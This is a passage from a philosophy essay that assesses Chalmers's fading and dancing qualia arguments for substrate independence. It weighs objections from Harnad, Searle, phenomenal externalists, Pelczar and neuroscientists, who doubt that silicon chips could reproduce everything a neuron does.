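The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the charge of circularity in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a commentary on the 2011 paper. He starts from the difference between modelling a thing and being one. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle, but it isn't round. A computational model of a furnace doesn't heat a real house, and a computational heart doesn't pump blood. Nobody confuses these models with the real thing, because anyone can observe heat and pumping. But only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so a model of a brain could lack feeling without anyone else being able to tell.

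Harnad suggests that feeling, like heating, may require some physical property that computation alone does not supply. He calls this view "dynamism". He does not claim that only neurons can produce feeling, a kind of view he calls "neuralism", and he says his criticism does not depend on it.

He then applies this to the switch. Suppose that flipping it takes a system from feeling to not feeling. Chalmers has stipulated that the system's functioning stays the same, so it would say that it was feeling in both states. This would be true in the first state and false in the second. Harnad writes that "you get out of a premise what you put into it", and concludes that the system's failure to report a change doesn't show whether its feeling changed.

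Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Chalmers's argument. Chalmers keeps the organisation constant because his opponent thinks that an isomorph could have different experiences or none, and a reductio may start from a case that the opponent considers possible. Chalmers also used the word "thin" for a kind of noticing that had no functional effects, but Harnad takes him to claim that the difference in feeling between the two states would have to be thin, and replies that it could be as great as the difference between day and night. The reductio in fact requires a large change in experience, such as from bright red to bright blue.

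Harnad adds that switching between real planets and a simulation of them would not show that the simulated planets move. That is true, but Chalmers's argument does not apply to planets. It depends on a subject who makes judgements about the property in question, and the solar system makes no judgements about its motion. So the argument does not imply that every property is an organisational invariant.

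Harnad's objection to a parenthetical remark in the 2011 version is stronger. Chalmers writes there that if noticing is defined functionally, "as it should be", the system has no room for any noticing. Harnad replies that it feels like something to notice, and that the dispute is about whether computation can produce feeling at all. I think he is right. If noticing is partly a feeling, Chalmers can't use a definition to show that it stays constant when the material changes, because a biological theorist would have no reason to accept the definition.

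As a fallback, Chalmers says that noticing of a non-functional kind could not change the system's processing, and that the system could not even mention it. He then appeals to the principle that a subject could always notice a change in experience, and that this noticing could have effects. But for changes within a single subject, this principle is very close to the conclusion, because it rules out any change of experience that could not affect processing. The 1995 version is less open to this objection, because the supposed absurdity there is that an attentive subject doesn't notice the change, and Chalmers argues separately that the subject would form no new judgement.

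In the 2011 paper, Chalmers also replies to an earlier form of Harnad's objection, which he attributes to Searle, Harnad and many others. He says that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, because a hurricane has to involve wind and air. In general, a simulation that shares a system's causal topology replicates the system's organisational invariants and only simulates its other properties. This seems right, but Chalmers can't use it to defend the dancing argument against Harnad, because that argument is his reason for thinking that feeling is an organisational invariant. Harnad hasn't shown that feeling resembles heat, either. He says only that Chalmers hasn't excluded the possibility, and he adds that he isn't claiming that a system could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing.

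Other criticism of the 2011 paper does not challenge this step. Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, lists the invariance of mental properties among Chalmers's main theses, but she attacks his account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The replacement arguments do not need that account. They require the new parts in Joe's head to affect the remaining neurons as the old cells did, whether or not that counts as running a program.

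### Searle's patient

Searle's case of a patient going blind, which Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), directly challenges F7. As surgeons gradually put silicon into the patient's brain, his experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same. He wants to cry out that he can't see, but to his amazement he hears his own voice give the doctors the usual answers.

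If this could happen, fading qualia would not involve the massive error that Chalmers finds implausible. The patient knows what is happening to him but can't say so. (Searle also suggests that the patient might become paralysed. Chalmers sets this aside, because a paralysed patient no longer has the original organisation.)

Chalmers replies that the patient has no room for the new beliefs. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

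1. Unless a very strong form of dualism is true, a new belief must show up in some process in the system, even if it doesn't affect behaviour.
2. The patient's remaining neurons are a subset of those that supported his usual beliefs, and they work as they did before.
3. Searle would not want to say that the silicon supports the new beliefs.
4. An interaction between neurons and silicon that produced new beliefs without changing any processing would be magical.
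5. So the patient does not come to believe that he is going blind, and he feels no amazement about it.

If this reply doesn't depend on functionalism about belief, it needs more than the idea that beliefs can't change without some physical change. Surgeons have replaced much of the patient's brain, which is a large physical change, so a change in his beliefs would be consistent with that idea. Chalmers makes a stronger case by going through the places where the new belief could be and ruling out each one. To do that, he has to assume that changing a neuron's neighbours doesn't make it begin to support a new belief if it goes on working as before.

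A biological theorist can find this plausible without accepting substrate independence. When brain damage leads someone to form strange new beliefs, we would expect the surviving neurons to fire differently. But in Searle's patient, every surviving neuron fires just as it would have without the operation.

The assumption isn't certain, though. If four people sing the notes A, C, E and G, the result is an A minor seventh chord. If the person singing A stops, the other three produce a C major chord without changing what they sing. In the same way, if silicon contributes nothing to belief, the remaining neurons might in principle amount to a different belief from the one the whole brain supported.

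But this wouldn't give Searle what he needs. His patient acquires a belief that fits the situation exactly, along with suitable desire and amazement. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the leftover neurons happened to constitute these states at just the right time. Chalmers makes a similar point about the difference between thinking "Nice basketball game" and thinking that one is stuck in a bad horror movie. If that difference came merely from a change of material, he says, the rules connecting beliefs to physical states would be arbitrary and capricious.

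So the "no room" reply assumes something stronger than physical dependence but weaker than functionalism. It works well against Searle's example of the patient, and Chalmers doesn't beg the question by using it.

### A belief can fade too

A biological theorist has a better option than likening Joe to Searle's patient. She can say that Joe gains no new beliefs and gradually loses his old ones. This is close to the view Pylyshyn found astonishing, that a speaker whose brain cells were replaced would keep talking but eventually stop meaning anything. Joe still exclaims about the bright uniforms, but his belief that they look bright has weakened along with the experience, so unlike Searle's patient he isn't amazed and has no secret wish to cry out.

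Chalmers's reply to Searle doesn't answer this view, because he argues only that Joe can't form new beliefs. If Joe can lose beliefs, he may have fewer real opinions about his experience than he seems to, rather than mistaken ones. F8 also becomes doubtful, since someone who has lost many of his beliefs may not be fully rational, even if he sounds sensible. The "strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition" that Chalmers objects to would disappear, because the two would fade together.

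To rule out the possibility that Joe's beliefs fade along with his experience, Chalmers needs the functional construal of judgement, or something close to it. The biological theorist can resist by saying that all Joe's beliefs have faded. But after the game, Joe argues about the referee, remembers where he parked and drives home, and she would have to say that he only partly believes he lives at the address he drives to. That is hard to accept for anyone whose doubts are about experience, and the ordinary reasons for attributing beliefs count against it. She can recognise the force of those reasons without first accepting substrate independence.

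Someone who thinks that belief also depends on biology will not be persuaded. She can say that Joe's circuits explain his driving without appeal to beliefs, and Chalmers has no further argument that would force her to agree. This makes F7 disputable for ordinary beliefs, but it doesn't show that Chalmers begs the question, because functionalism about belief has support independent of functionalism about experience.

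A more careful opponent would say that Joe keeps his beliefs about the referee and the car, and that only his beliefs about his own experience change. This exception is ad hoc unless beliefs about experience differ from other beliefs in some relevant way, and there is a good case that they do.

### Beliefs that contain an experience

Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, distinguishes two components of phenomenal consciousness. Someone looking at a ripe strawberry is in a state with a reddish character, which is the experiential component. She is also aware of that state and knows what it is like, which is the cognitive component. Some philosophers think the first can't occur without the second. Shabasson cites Joseph Levine's remark that qualia "necessitate awareness of them" and Philip Goff's view that anyone who feels a pain knows how it feels.

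If Levine is right, Joe's faded pink experience comes with an awareness of faded pink. This would help Chalmers with F10 by explaining why a conscious subject couldn't be badly out of touch with his own experience. But it would undermine F7, because Joe's awareness would depend on his experience, and he and the spectator would be aware of different things despite having the same organisation.

So Chalmers's argument works only if a single meaning of "judge" makes both premises plausible. If judging is just being in a state with a certain causal role, F7 is secure, but a biological theorist may not be surprised that such a state can fail to match what the subject feels. If judging includes the kind of awareness that comes with experience, a mismatch is much harder to believe, but organisation no longer guarantees that Joe judges as the spectator does.

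The problem arises even on Chalmers's own view, because he came to hold that experiences partly constitute some beliefs about them. He defended this in 2003 in an account of phenomenal concepts, which people form by attending to an experience and thinking of its quality. When the spectator attends to the red of a uniform and thinks "my experience is like this", the quality he experiences helps determine what he is thinking. Someone with a different experience could not have exactly the same thought.

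In a note he added to the 2011 paper, Chalmers accepts that computation can't wholly explain intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs), because phenomenal and environmental properties play a role in some of them. He still thinks the right computation is sufficient for a mind under the actual laws of nature. But if he inferred that organisation fixes beliefs that involve experiences because it fixes those experiences, he would be using the conclusion of the replacement arguments to support one of their premises.

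A post about fading qualia on the blog Vacchablogga points out that if experiences partly constitute judgements about them, functional states fix those judgements only if they also fix the experiences. The post says it would be "obviously question-begging" for a defender of the argument to assume that functional states fix the experiences. I agree, so for judgements of this kind, F7 in its full strength begs the question.

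How much this weakens Chalmers's argument depends on which of Joe's judgements are still false when his experience supplies some of their content. In the following table, Joe's experience has faded to a dull pink, and two slightly different reds look the same to him.

| Joe's judgement | If organisation fixes all of its content | If his experience supplies some of its content |
|---|---|---|
| My experience is like this | False, because he means bright red, as the spectator does | True, because he means the faded pink that he has |
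| My experience is vivid | False | Depends on how he acquired the concept of vividness |
| These two reds look different to me | False | False |
| My experience is as it was this morning, before the operation | False | False |

The first judgement turns out to be true. Joe picks out his own faded pink and correctly thinks that his experience is like that. His belief differs from the spectator's, although they use the same words.

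The case of vividness is less clear. If Joe had a normal brain until recently, his concept of vividness may still derive from his earlier, brighter experiences, in which case his judgement that his present ones are vivid is false. If surgeons built him in his present state, he may never have had brighter experiences than these. "Vivid" may then mean something like "near the top of my range", which would make him right again. He would be like the intermediate systems in an inverted qualia case, which Chalmers accepts as no more problematic than inversion itself because they aren't systematically wrong about their experiences.

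The judgement about the two reds is more useful to Chalmers. Suppose Joe attends to one uniform and forms a concept of its quality, then does the same with another, and judges that the qualities are different. Both concepts pick out the same faded pink, so his judgement is false even if his experience supplies the content of both. Chalmers need only assume that Joe's concept of difference is the ordinary one. Joe's use of the concept independently supports this assumption, because he sorts things, refuses substitutes and draws inferences with it as everyone else does.

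This gives Chalmers a way to avoid begging the question, provided that fading removes distinctions between shades. He thinks it must, because if every distinction lasted until the end and then vanished, that would be another sudden disappearance. But I don't think this follows. When someone slowly turns down the contrast on a photograph, all the differences between its shades get smaller together. If x and y stand for the strength of two experiences before fading, and fading multiplies both by k, the difference between them is

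k|x − y|.

This stays above zero as long as k does, and shrinks smoothly to zero as k does. Every distinction therefore fades gradually and disappears only when k reaches zero.

If Joe's experience faded like this, he would be right about which shades looked different, but he might be wrong about how different they looked unless he measured the difference against the rest of his own range. If his experience also supplies the content of his concepts, he could be right about most of what he experiences, and F9 would be false. Chalmers could answer that there is a smallest possible difference in experience, so the finest distinctions would have to disappear first. This is plausible for human experience as we know it, but much less obviously true of Joe's.

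The Vacchablogga post suggests another solution, which is to replace F7 with the weaker premise that functional states determine a person's judgements about whether their experience has changed. In the fading case, this means replacing one person's neurons over time, so that Joe can compare his present experience with his past one. He wrongly judges that his experience is the same as it was this morning.

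The modest premise requires only that organisation fixes whether a person comparing two experiences judges them the same or different, not that it fixes every thought about an experience's quality. Someone who doubts substrate independence can accept this premise for the same reasons that support a functional view of other comparisons. She could still agree with Harnad that noticing a change is itself a feeling. But if this feeling came with a new belief that something had changed, she would have the same difficulty as Searle in explaining how that belief could form while the organisation stayed the same.

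The modest premise does weaken the fading argument in another respect, because Joe's mistake is now partly about the past. If the surgeons took years to replace his neurons, it wouldn't be very surprising if he didn't realise that his experience used to be brighter, since people can easily lose track of slow changes. A biological theorist could accept this mistake more comfortably than the idea that Joe is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing now.

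The dancing argument loses much less force, because the subject has to remember only the previous second. He looks at the apple, someone flips the switch, and his experience turns from red to blue. He judges that the apple looks the same as it did a moment ago. If his memory still picks out the earlier red, he wrongly equates red with blue. If the new circuit has also altered the quality of his memory, he wrongly thinks he was seeing blue before the flip. So he is mistaken about a large and very recent change, whether or not his experience supplies some of the content of his beliefs.

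## Environment, body and history

Critics of Chalmers also say he assumes that internal causal organisation captures a mind's connections with the outside world. That would be a strong assumption, since many philosophers think that two people whose brains are exactly alike can believe different things because they live in different places. Yet F7, the premise that Joe judges his experience as the spectator judges his own, rests on an inference from the same organisation to the same judgement.

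### Twin Earth

Content externalism is the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside her head. The best-known argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam, who in the 1970s imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a man on Earth thinks that water quenches thirst. His double on Twin Earth, whose brain is in the same state, would express his own thought in the same words. But the man on Earth is thinking about H2O, and his double about XYZ, which isn't water. In *It ain't in the head*, an unsympathetic account of externalism, Fodor (2009) reduces the case to two glasses that look alike, only one of which contains water.

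If Putnam is right, the organisation inside someone's head doesn't settle what he believes. Similarly, the organisation inside a simple change detector doesn't settle what its output indicates. If an engineer connects the detector to a light sensor, its output indicates that a light has gone on or off. If she connects it to a pressure plate instead, the same output indicates that someone has stepped on or off a mat, although nothing inside the device is different.

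Chalmers accepts that some mental properties depend partly on the environment, and in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* he excludes them from his claim. Knowledge is one example, and belief is another on views that tie its content to the believer's surroundings. Chalmers says that organisation still captures whatever the brain contributes to these properties. When he appeals to Lewis's analysis, he adds that two systems with the same organisation share their psychological properties only if they are suitably related to the environment.

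Chalmers explicitly denies the general claim that critics say he assumes. His replacement arguments don't need that claim, so he doesn't rely on it by accident either.

### What replacement leaves alone

Suppose that a belief depends on organisation, surroundings and past together:

belief = f(organisation, surroundings, past).

Content externalists hold that mental content depends on environment and history, but replacing neurons with chips changes neither. Joe sits in the same arena as the spectator and looks at the same uniforms. If Joe is the spectator himself, halfway through a long series of operations, he also learned the word "red" from the same parents. Even less changes in the dancing case, where the apple stays on the desk and the subject's whole life up to that moment is the same whether or not someone flips the switch.

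An externalist about belief can therefore accept F7 and its counterpart D7, the claim that flipping the switch produces no new judgement. To reject them, she would have to add the believer's material to the formula as a fourth term. Some biological theorists would add it, but Twin Earth doesn't support doing so, because Putnam's doubles are made of the same material.

The body raises a similar issue. Many cognitive scientists think that the brain alone is too small a system to have a mind. As Thompson (2018), in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, explains, they hold that cognition depends on the body in two ways. The body beyond the brain affects what goes on in cognition, and it is also a proper part of the cognitive system. Chalmers could be in trouble if his silicon systems were bare brains. But Chalmers gives every system in the series a body, so someone who thinks minds need bodies can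 follow him to the end of it. She will only refuse to extend his conclusion to an isomorph of the brain that has no body. (If she thinks that the body must be alive and have a metabolism, her objection is about which parts silicon can replace.)

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026), the philosopher Michael Pelczar takes the opposite view of belief. He holds that what someone believes is intrinsic to her and depends on how her brain turns input into output. On his account, a duplicate of your brain in a vat has all your beliefs, though many of them are false. Likewise, a man keeps his beliefs if surgeons reroute his nerves so that his brain moves his body in quite different ways. A content externalist would object that a brain that has always been in a vat can't have thoughts about basketball. The replacement arguments don't depend on who is right, since neither Joe nor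 the man with the switch is in a vat.

### When experience itself depends on the past

Externalism becomes a real threat when philosophers extend it from belief to experience. Fred Dretske, William Lycan and Michael Tye have all defended phenomenal externalism, on which how an experience feels depends partly on the subject's environment or history. Their reasoning has this general form:

1. How an experience feels depends on what it represents. For example, seeing a uniform as red is representing it as having a certain colour.
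2. What a state represents depends partly on the subject's environment or history.
3. So how an experience feels depends partly on the subject's environment or history.

Dretske explained representation in terms of biological function. A state of the visual system represents red if the system has the function of indicating red through that state, and it has this function because of how it evolved. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on Dretske's account none of his states has a biological function. Dretske accepted that Swampman would therefore have no experiences.

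A phenomenal externalist of this kind denies Chalmers's invariance principle, but she isn't a biological theorist and may think that silicon would do just as well as neurons. The principle implies that an isomorph's material makes no difference to its experience, and that nothing else outside its organisation does either. She rejects only the second claim.

Chalmers doesn't separate these opponents when he sets up the fading argument. He supposes "without loss of generality" that Robot lacks experience because it is made of silicon. This is fine against a biological theorist, but it does lose some generality, because a system's past, like its material, is outside its functional organisation, and replacing a person's neurons can't change his past.

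Suppose that surgeons replace all the spectator's neurons with chips over several months, and he then goes to a basketball game. Robot, in the next seat, was assembled yesterday from the same kind of chips, in corresponding states. The two have the same organisation, material and type of body, and they are watching the same game. Both say that they have loved basketball since childhood. Only the spectator has, because Robot had never seen anything before yesterday.

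| View | Spectator after full replacement | Robot assembled yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance | Same experiences as before | Same experiences as the spectator |
| Biological theory | No experience, or different experience | No experience, or different experience |
| Phenomenal externalism based on history | Same experiences as before | Possibly no experience |

If the fading argument is about a series of operations on one man, it supports a conclusion about the middle column. Chalmers calls the last system in the series "essentially a copy of Robot", but it copies only Robot's chips and their organisation, not its past. A biological theorist can't use this difference to object, since she thinks silicon would deprive both systems of normal experience for the same reason. But an externalist can accept every step of the argument for the spectator and still doubt that Robot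 feels anything.

### Tye's homunculi

Tye takes roughly this position in *Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips* (2019). According to Phillips's (2020) review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, the argument compares three cases. In the first, a billion people exchange radio messages with each other and with an artificial body, together reproducing a mind's functional organisation. In the second, aliens much smaller than elementary particles build spacecraft that behave like the chemical elements, and a human who visits their region of space gradually comes to be made of these craft. In the third, someone has replaced a human's neurons one by one with silicon chips.

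Tye judges that the visitor and the person with the chips are conscious, but that the system of a billion people isn't. He thinks the best explanation is that history matters to experience, since the first two began as ordinary conscious humans and the system didn't.

Tye argues that this system feels nothing by comparing it to a large corporation. He adds that it would hardly be tragic if the system's artificial body fell into a coma, and that there would be nothing wrong with dismantling the system after an hour. Block complains in his reply that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of the word or its variants. Tye's judgements seem weak as evidence, because someone who suspected that the system was conscious would not agree that dismantling it was harmless.

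Phillips has a more damaging objection, which is that Tye never makes clear how closely the billion people reproduce a human mind. If they match only the causal relations that everyday psychology mentions, as the comparison with a corporation suggests, then their organisation differs from a person's at a finer grain. The visitor and the person with the chips keep that finer organisation, so it could explain why only they are conscious, and history would be unnecessary. Elsewhere Tye suggests that each person stands in for one neuron. This would rule out the simpler explanation, but then the system isn't much like a corporation, and it is less obvious that it feels nothing. (A billion people would also be too few. With about 10^11 neurons in a brain, each of them would have to do the work of a hundred.)

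Tye therefore gives little reason to believe that history matters. But his position shows that someone can accept the gradual replacement argument and still reject the invariance principle.

Chalmers could challenge Tye with the series in which homunculi replace neurons one at a time. If gradual replacement preserves experience, the person at the end of the series is conscious, even though a crowd of homunculi now does all his brain's work. On the historical view, a second crowd with the same organisation might not be conscious if people had set it up from scratch. So the externalist has to say that two crowds could be doing exactly the same thing today while only one supports experience, because they started differently. This is strange, but it doesn't contradict anything the externalist believes.

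### Varying history and speed

Chalmers admits that his arguments leave loopholes for views on which experience depends on history. His example is a man who sees red because he was born in the Northern Hemisphere, while his physical twin, born in the Southern, sees green. Chalmers says the dancing scenario can't test such views, because flipping the switch doesn't change the subject's history, though history can vary in a fading scenario.

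He must mean the history of the whole subject. The subject's two circuits can have very different pasts. One may have grown over thirty years, while an engineer may have finished the other this morning. If experience depended on the age or origin of the active circuit, flipping the switch would make the subject's qualia dance. The dancing argument therefore counts against the view that experience depends on the history of the parts, but not against the view that a subject needs a certain kind of past.

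Chalmers doesn't describe a fading case in which history varies, but one is easy to construct. Suppose thirty-one people at the game all have the same organisation today but different histories. The first was born thirty years ago. Engineers assembled the second twenty-nine years ago, as a duplicate of the first at the age of one, and he has lived a matching life since. They assembled the third a year later, as a duplicate of the first at the age of two, and so on until the last, whom they assembled this morning. If the first has vivid experience and the last has none, then somewhere along the series experience either stops suddenly or fades. If it fades, one of these people has dim experience and, by F7, judges it to be vivid.

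The externalist has a good reply here. F7 was safe in the original argument because everyone in the series could have the same past. Now their pasts differ, and content externalists think a person's past helps determine what he believes. If representing anything requires the right history, belief and experience both require it. People with less of this history may then have less of both, so nobody in the series has to be badly wrong about his experience.

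A biological theorist can also say that belief fades along with experience, but she then has to explain why belief would need living tissue. The externalist can explain the fading by her theory of representation, which she holds for reasons unrelated to silicon. Davidson introduced Swampman in a discussion of thought and held that the creature would have no thoughts. So if Chalmers used F7 to rule out dependence on history, he would be assuming that this kind of externalism about belief is false, which would need a separate argument.

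He could limit his claim to the part of belief that the brain contributes. The two men in Putnam's story seem to share something, such as the thought that the clear liquid around here quenches thirst. If all thirty-one people likewise shared an inner judgement that their experience was vivid, some of them would be wrong after all. An externalist of Dretske's sort would answer that someone with no relevant past has no thoughts, not even inner ones. She would then have to say that the person whom engineers assembled this morning believes nothing, though he can explain the offside rule and find the exit. This counts against her view, because we ordinarily attribute beliefs to people who can do such things.

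Chalmers rejects dependence on history for a different reason. He agrees that someone's past affects her experience by changing her brain. But he finds it implausible that her past could affect her experience without leaving any trace in her brain or in anything else nearby. This would be a "nonlocal" effect of distant events on present qualia.

The objection works well against the example about hemispheres, where a birthplace would have to change an experience from red to green decades later. Phenomenal externalists don't have to believe in that kind of influence. A forged banknote can match a real one down to the last fibre and differ only in where it was printed. The real note's origin is part of what makes it money, even though the mint exerts no force on it. Externalists think something similar is true of representing red, and so of seeing red.

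Still, a headache doesn't seem to depend on relations to other things, as a banknote's genuineness partly does. It seems to be going on here and now, and it is hard to believe that a person could lack it only because she was assembled yesterday. This intuition gives people who doubt that silicon can feel pain a reason to accept Chalmers's assumption. Most biological theorists think that experience depends on what is happening in the body at the time, so Chalmers doesn't beg the question against them. But against phenomenal externalists he has only the intuition, which they already know about and reject.

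The loophole about speed is easier to close. If an isomorph runs a thousand times faster than the spectator, one of its circuits wouldn't work with the rest of his brain. Chalmers suggests slowing the isomorph down first. The dancing argument would then show that the slowed isomorph has the spectator's experiences, leaving open only whether changing the speed inverts qualia. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

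He may be conceding too much. Suppose the isomorph has a dial that controls the speed of its whole brain, and engineers feed it a recording of the game whose speed changes to match. Turning the dial makes the isomorph go through the same sequence of states at a different rate. If that changed its experience from red to blue, it would fail to notice, just like the man with the switch. No parts are moved between systems or replaced, so the worry about creating a new person doesn't arise. Anyone who finds the original dancing case absurd should find this one absurd too.

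### From one subject to two

The dancing argument involves only one subject, and Pelczar based an objection on this. In *On an argument for functional invariance* (2008), according to the abstract on PhilPeople, he rejects a group of arguments for the principle because they establish at most a weaker "intra-subjective principle". This principle covers different stages of the same subject. If the spectator has the same organisation on Monday and on Friday, his experience has the same quality on both days, even if surgeons replaced his neurons on Wednesday. The principle leaves open whether someone else with that organisation has experience of the same quality.

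The gap is a real one. Suppose that each subject has her own fixed rule that assigns experiences to organisations. Write m_s(O) for the experience that subject s has when her organisation is O. The spectator's rule might give red where Robot's gives blue:

m_spectator(O) = red and m_Robot(O) = blue.

If neither rule ever changes, nobody's qualia dance. Both subjects are as good as anyone at noticing changes in their own experience, and the intra-subjective principle is true of them, but the invariance principle is false.

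To exclude this possibility, Chalmers needs a premise that connects different subjects. The natural candidate is that physical duplicates have the same experiences. With this premise, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that the spectator sees red and his silicon isomorph sees blue.
2. Surgeons replace the spectator's brain a tenth at a time until he is a physical duplicate of the isomorph. His organisation stays the same throughout.
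3. By the intra-subjective principle, he still sees red.
4. Physical duplicates have the same experiences.
5. So the isomorph sees red too, which contradicts the supposition.

Step 3 assumes that the spectator survives the operations. If he survives each replacement of a tenth of his brain, he survives all ten, because personal identity is transitive. An opponent who says that the final system is someone else must either identify the replacement that ended the spectator's existence or argue that survival comes in degrees.

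Chalmers already relies on something like step 4 when he infers, in D6, that the subject and his neighbour Bill have the same experience because they are physically alike. So Pelczar's objection exposes a premise that Chalmers uses without stating.

Pelczar states it openly in his 2026 paper, where he defends a version of the dancing argument. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is just like yours except that a computer running a huge set of spreadsheets does the work of the visual cortex. A switch exchanges the two, so that Blocky gets your cortex and you get his spreadsheets. Pelczar argues that Blocky's beliefs don't change when someone flips the switch, and that a sane, sober subject would not overlook a dramatic change in his experience. Blocky's experience must therefore be the same before and after. But after the exchange, his brain is physically indistinguishable from yours before it.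 Pelczar assumes that such brains have indistinguishable experiences, and concludes that Blocky's experience was like yours even when he was using the spreadsheets.

A biological theorist has good reason to accept this premise. She thinks experience depends on living tissue and what it does, so she should expect two brains with the same tissue doing the same things to produce the same experience, whatever she believes about silicon. The extra step from one subject to two therefore doesn't beg the question against her.

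The phenomenal externalist does reject it, because Swampman is a physical duplicate of a man who has experiences. But her doubt that Robot is conscious does not depend on its being made of silicon. She would also doubt that a duplicate of the spectator was conscious if engineers had assembled it yesterday out of ordinary neurons. A historical theory could allow that a silicon child sees red if it grew up among people and learned about colours as they did, provided that its parts had acquired the right functions along the way.

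## Whether a replacement part can do everything a neuron does

Both of Chalmers's arguments depend on swapping neurons for chips without disturbing the subject's functional organisation (F3 and D5). To keep that organisation unchanged, he stipulates that each chip performs "precisely the same local function" as the neuron it replaces.

Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. If they are right, F3 may be false, or the invariance principle may be true but never apply to silicon. Other critics say the stipulation begs the question by treating neurons and chips as interchangeable, but Chalmers assumes only that they have the same effects on neighbouring cells. A biological theorist can grant that and still hold that the chips contribute nothing to experience, a supposition Chalmers goes on to test.

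### More than spikes

On the simplest picture, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and then either fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, or doesn't. Even this would be hard for a chip to match. In 2021, the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London estimated how hard, using a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They fed the model cell random input through its synapses, the junctions where other neurons' signals arrive, and trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would spike. The networks needed five to eight layers of units to do this well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model cell, a single hidden layer was enough.

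The study examined only the spikes of a model cell, so a real neuron may well be more complicated. Still, the result gives Chalmers some support, because a chip could easily run an eight-layer network.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that many activities besides spikes are crucial to what a brain does. She is arguing against multiple realisability, the thesis that physically very different systems can have the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some do, but Cao thinks this was a bad bet because evolution has tangled up the brain's information processing with its metabolism.

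One of her examples is nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a silicon replacement would have to detect this molecule at more places than is feasible. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal to neurons. It isn't even clear that the neuron is the right unit to replace. Cao mentions that a single dendrite, one of the branches that receive signals, can release neurotransmitter locally while hardly affecting the rest of the cell.

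Neurons also strengthen and weaken their connections as they work, and Cao counts such internal changes as part of a neuron's output because they affect how it will respond later. Other cells influence these changes. Neurons grown in a dish develop unusual receptors, and neurons can't survive without glia. Chalmers is willing to replace the glia too, so he can require his chips to reproduce each newly discovered contribution.

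A neuron may fire partly to keep itself healthy. Seth cites a 2023 study in which Chintaluri and Vogels showed that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

Large groups of neurons also produce electrical rhythms, partly through movements of ions too weak to set off a spike. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes an experiment on fruit flies by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues. They showed each fly a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so they could tell from its brain activity which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but when the researchers stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more often. Faster rhythms that the brain itself generated also synchronized with the smaller object's flicker.

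Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on this combination of diffuse rhythms and point-to-point signals. The experiment supports a link between the rhythms and attention, but not the claim that flies would feel nothing without the rhythms. It does suggest that a replacement part would have to reproduce a neuron's role in the rhythms as well as its point-to-point signals.

| What a neuron does | What a replacement would have to do |
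|---|---|
| Fires in response to its inputs | Fire when the neuron would have fired |
| Releases and responds to nitric oxide | Detect and release it at a great many points |
| Alters its connections with use | Alter its own connections in the same way |
| Fires some spikes to limit chemical damage | Fire the same spikes without suffering the damage |
| Contributes to rhythms across a region | Generate matching electrical currents |

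### The same effects from a different cause

Seth concludes from the protective spikes that a neuron's firing can't be separated from its metabolism. That may be true of neurons, but a chip wouldn't need a metabolism to fire at the same moments. It could keep a running estimate of the level of damaging compounds the neuron would have built up and fire when the estimate got too high, so the neighbouring cells would receive the same spikes.

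The chip could treat anything else inside the neuron this way, as long as it matters to other cells only through its effects on them. But there might be far too much to track. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith describes the inside of a cell as a "molecular storm", in which water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by biasing this random motion in useful directions. No chip could follow every collision. Cao points out that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. She suggests that such computational demands could make some simulations impossible in the time and space available, even if a computer could carry them out in theory.

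Most of the storm presumably averages out before it affects other cells, since brains work fairly reliably in spite of it. Seth warns against taking this for granted. He calls a higher-level description causally closed if knowing the lower-level details wouldn't help anyone predict or control what happens at the higher level. Engineers design computers this way so that programmers can ignore the physics of transistors, but brains evolved without anyone keeping their levels separate. Researchers have begun to develop measures of causal closure, and may be able to use them to find out how much detail a replacement part must reproduce. People could accept the findings whatever they thought about silicon minds.

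Chalmers considers whether a silicon replacement might have too little room to do its work. But the computing could happen outside the head. A radio signal takes less than a microsecond to reach a building a hundred metres away and return, which is a tiny delay for a neuron. The sensors and emitters would still have to be in the brain, and nitric oxide is a problem for them.

That problem is worst in the middle of the series. A fully silicon brain wouldn't need to detect real nitric oxide, because neighbouring chips can communicate digitally, but Joe's half-replaced brain would need to detect it wherever silicon met living tissue.

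### Imperfect copies

Godfrey-Smith's more basic objection is that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A replacement part might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might fall slightly out of step, and however close the match, one could ask for a closer one. He argues that small differences would accumulate during a gradual replacement and change both the system's inner workings and its behaviour, so we would have no reason to expect its experience to stay the same.

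When Godfrey-Smith presented this as a talk, Chalmers replied with a point from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. Brains are noisy, so a neuron's response to a given input falls somewhere within a band of possible responses. A chip that always stays within the band does as well as the neuron reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that Chalmers is considering only one operation at a time. Neurons' own activity constantly changes the rules they follow, so small differences compound.

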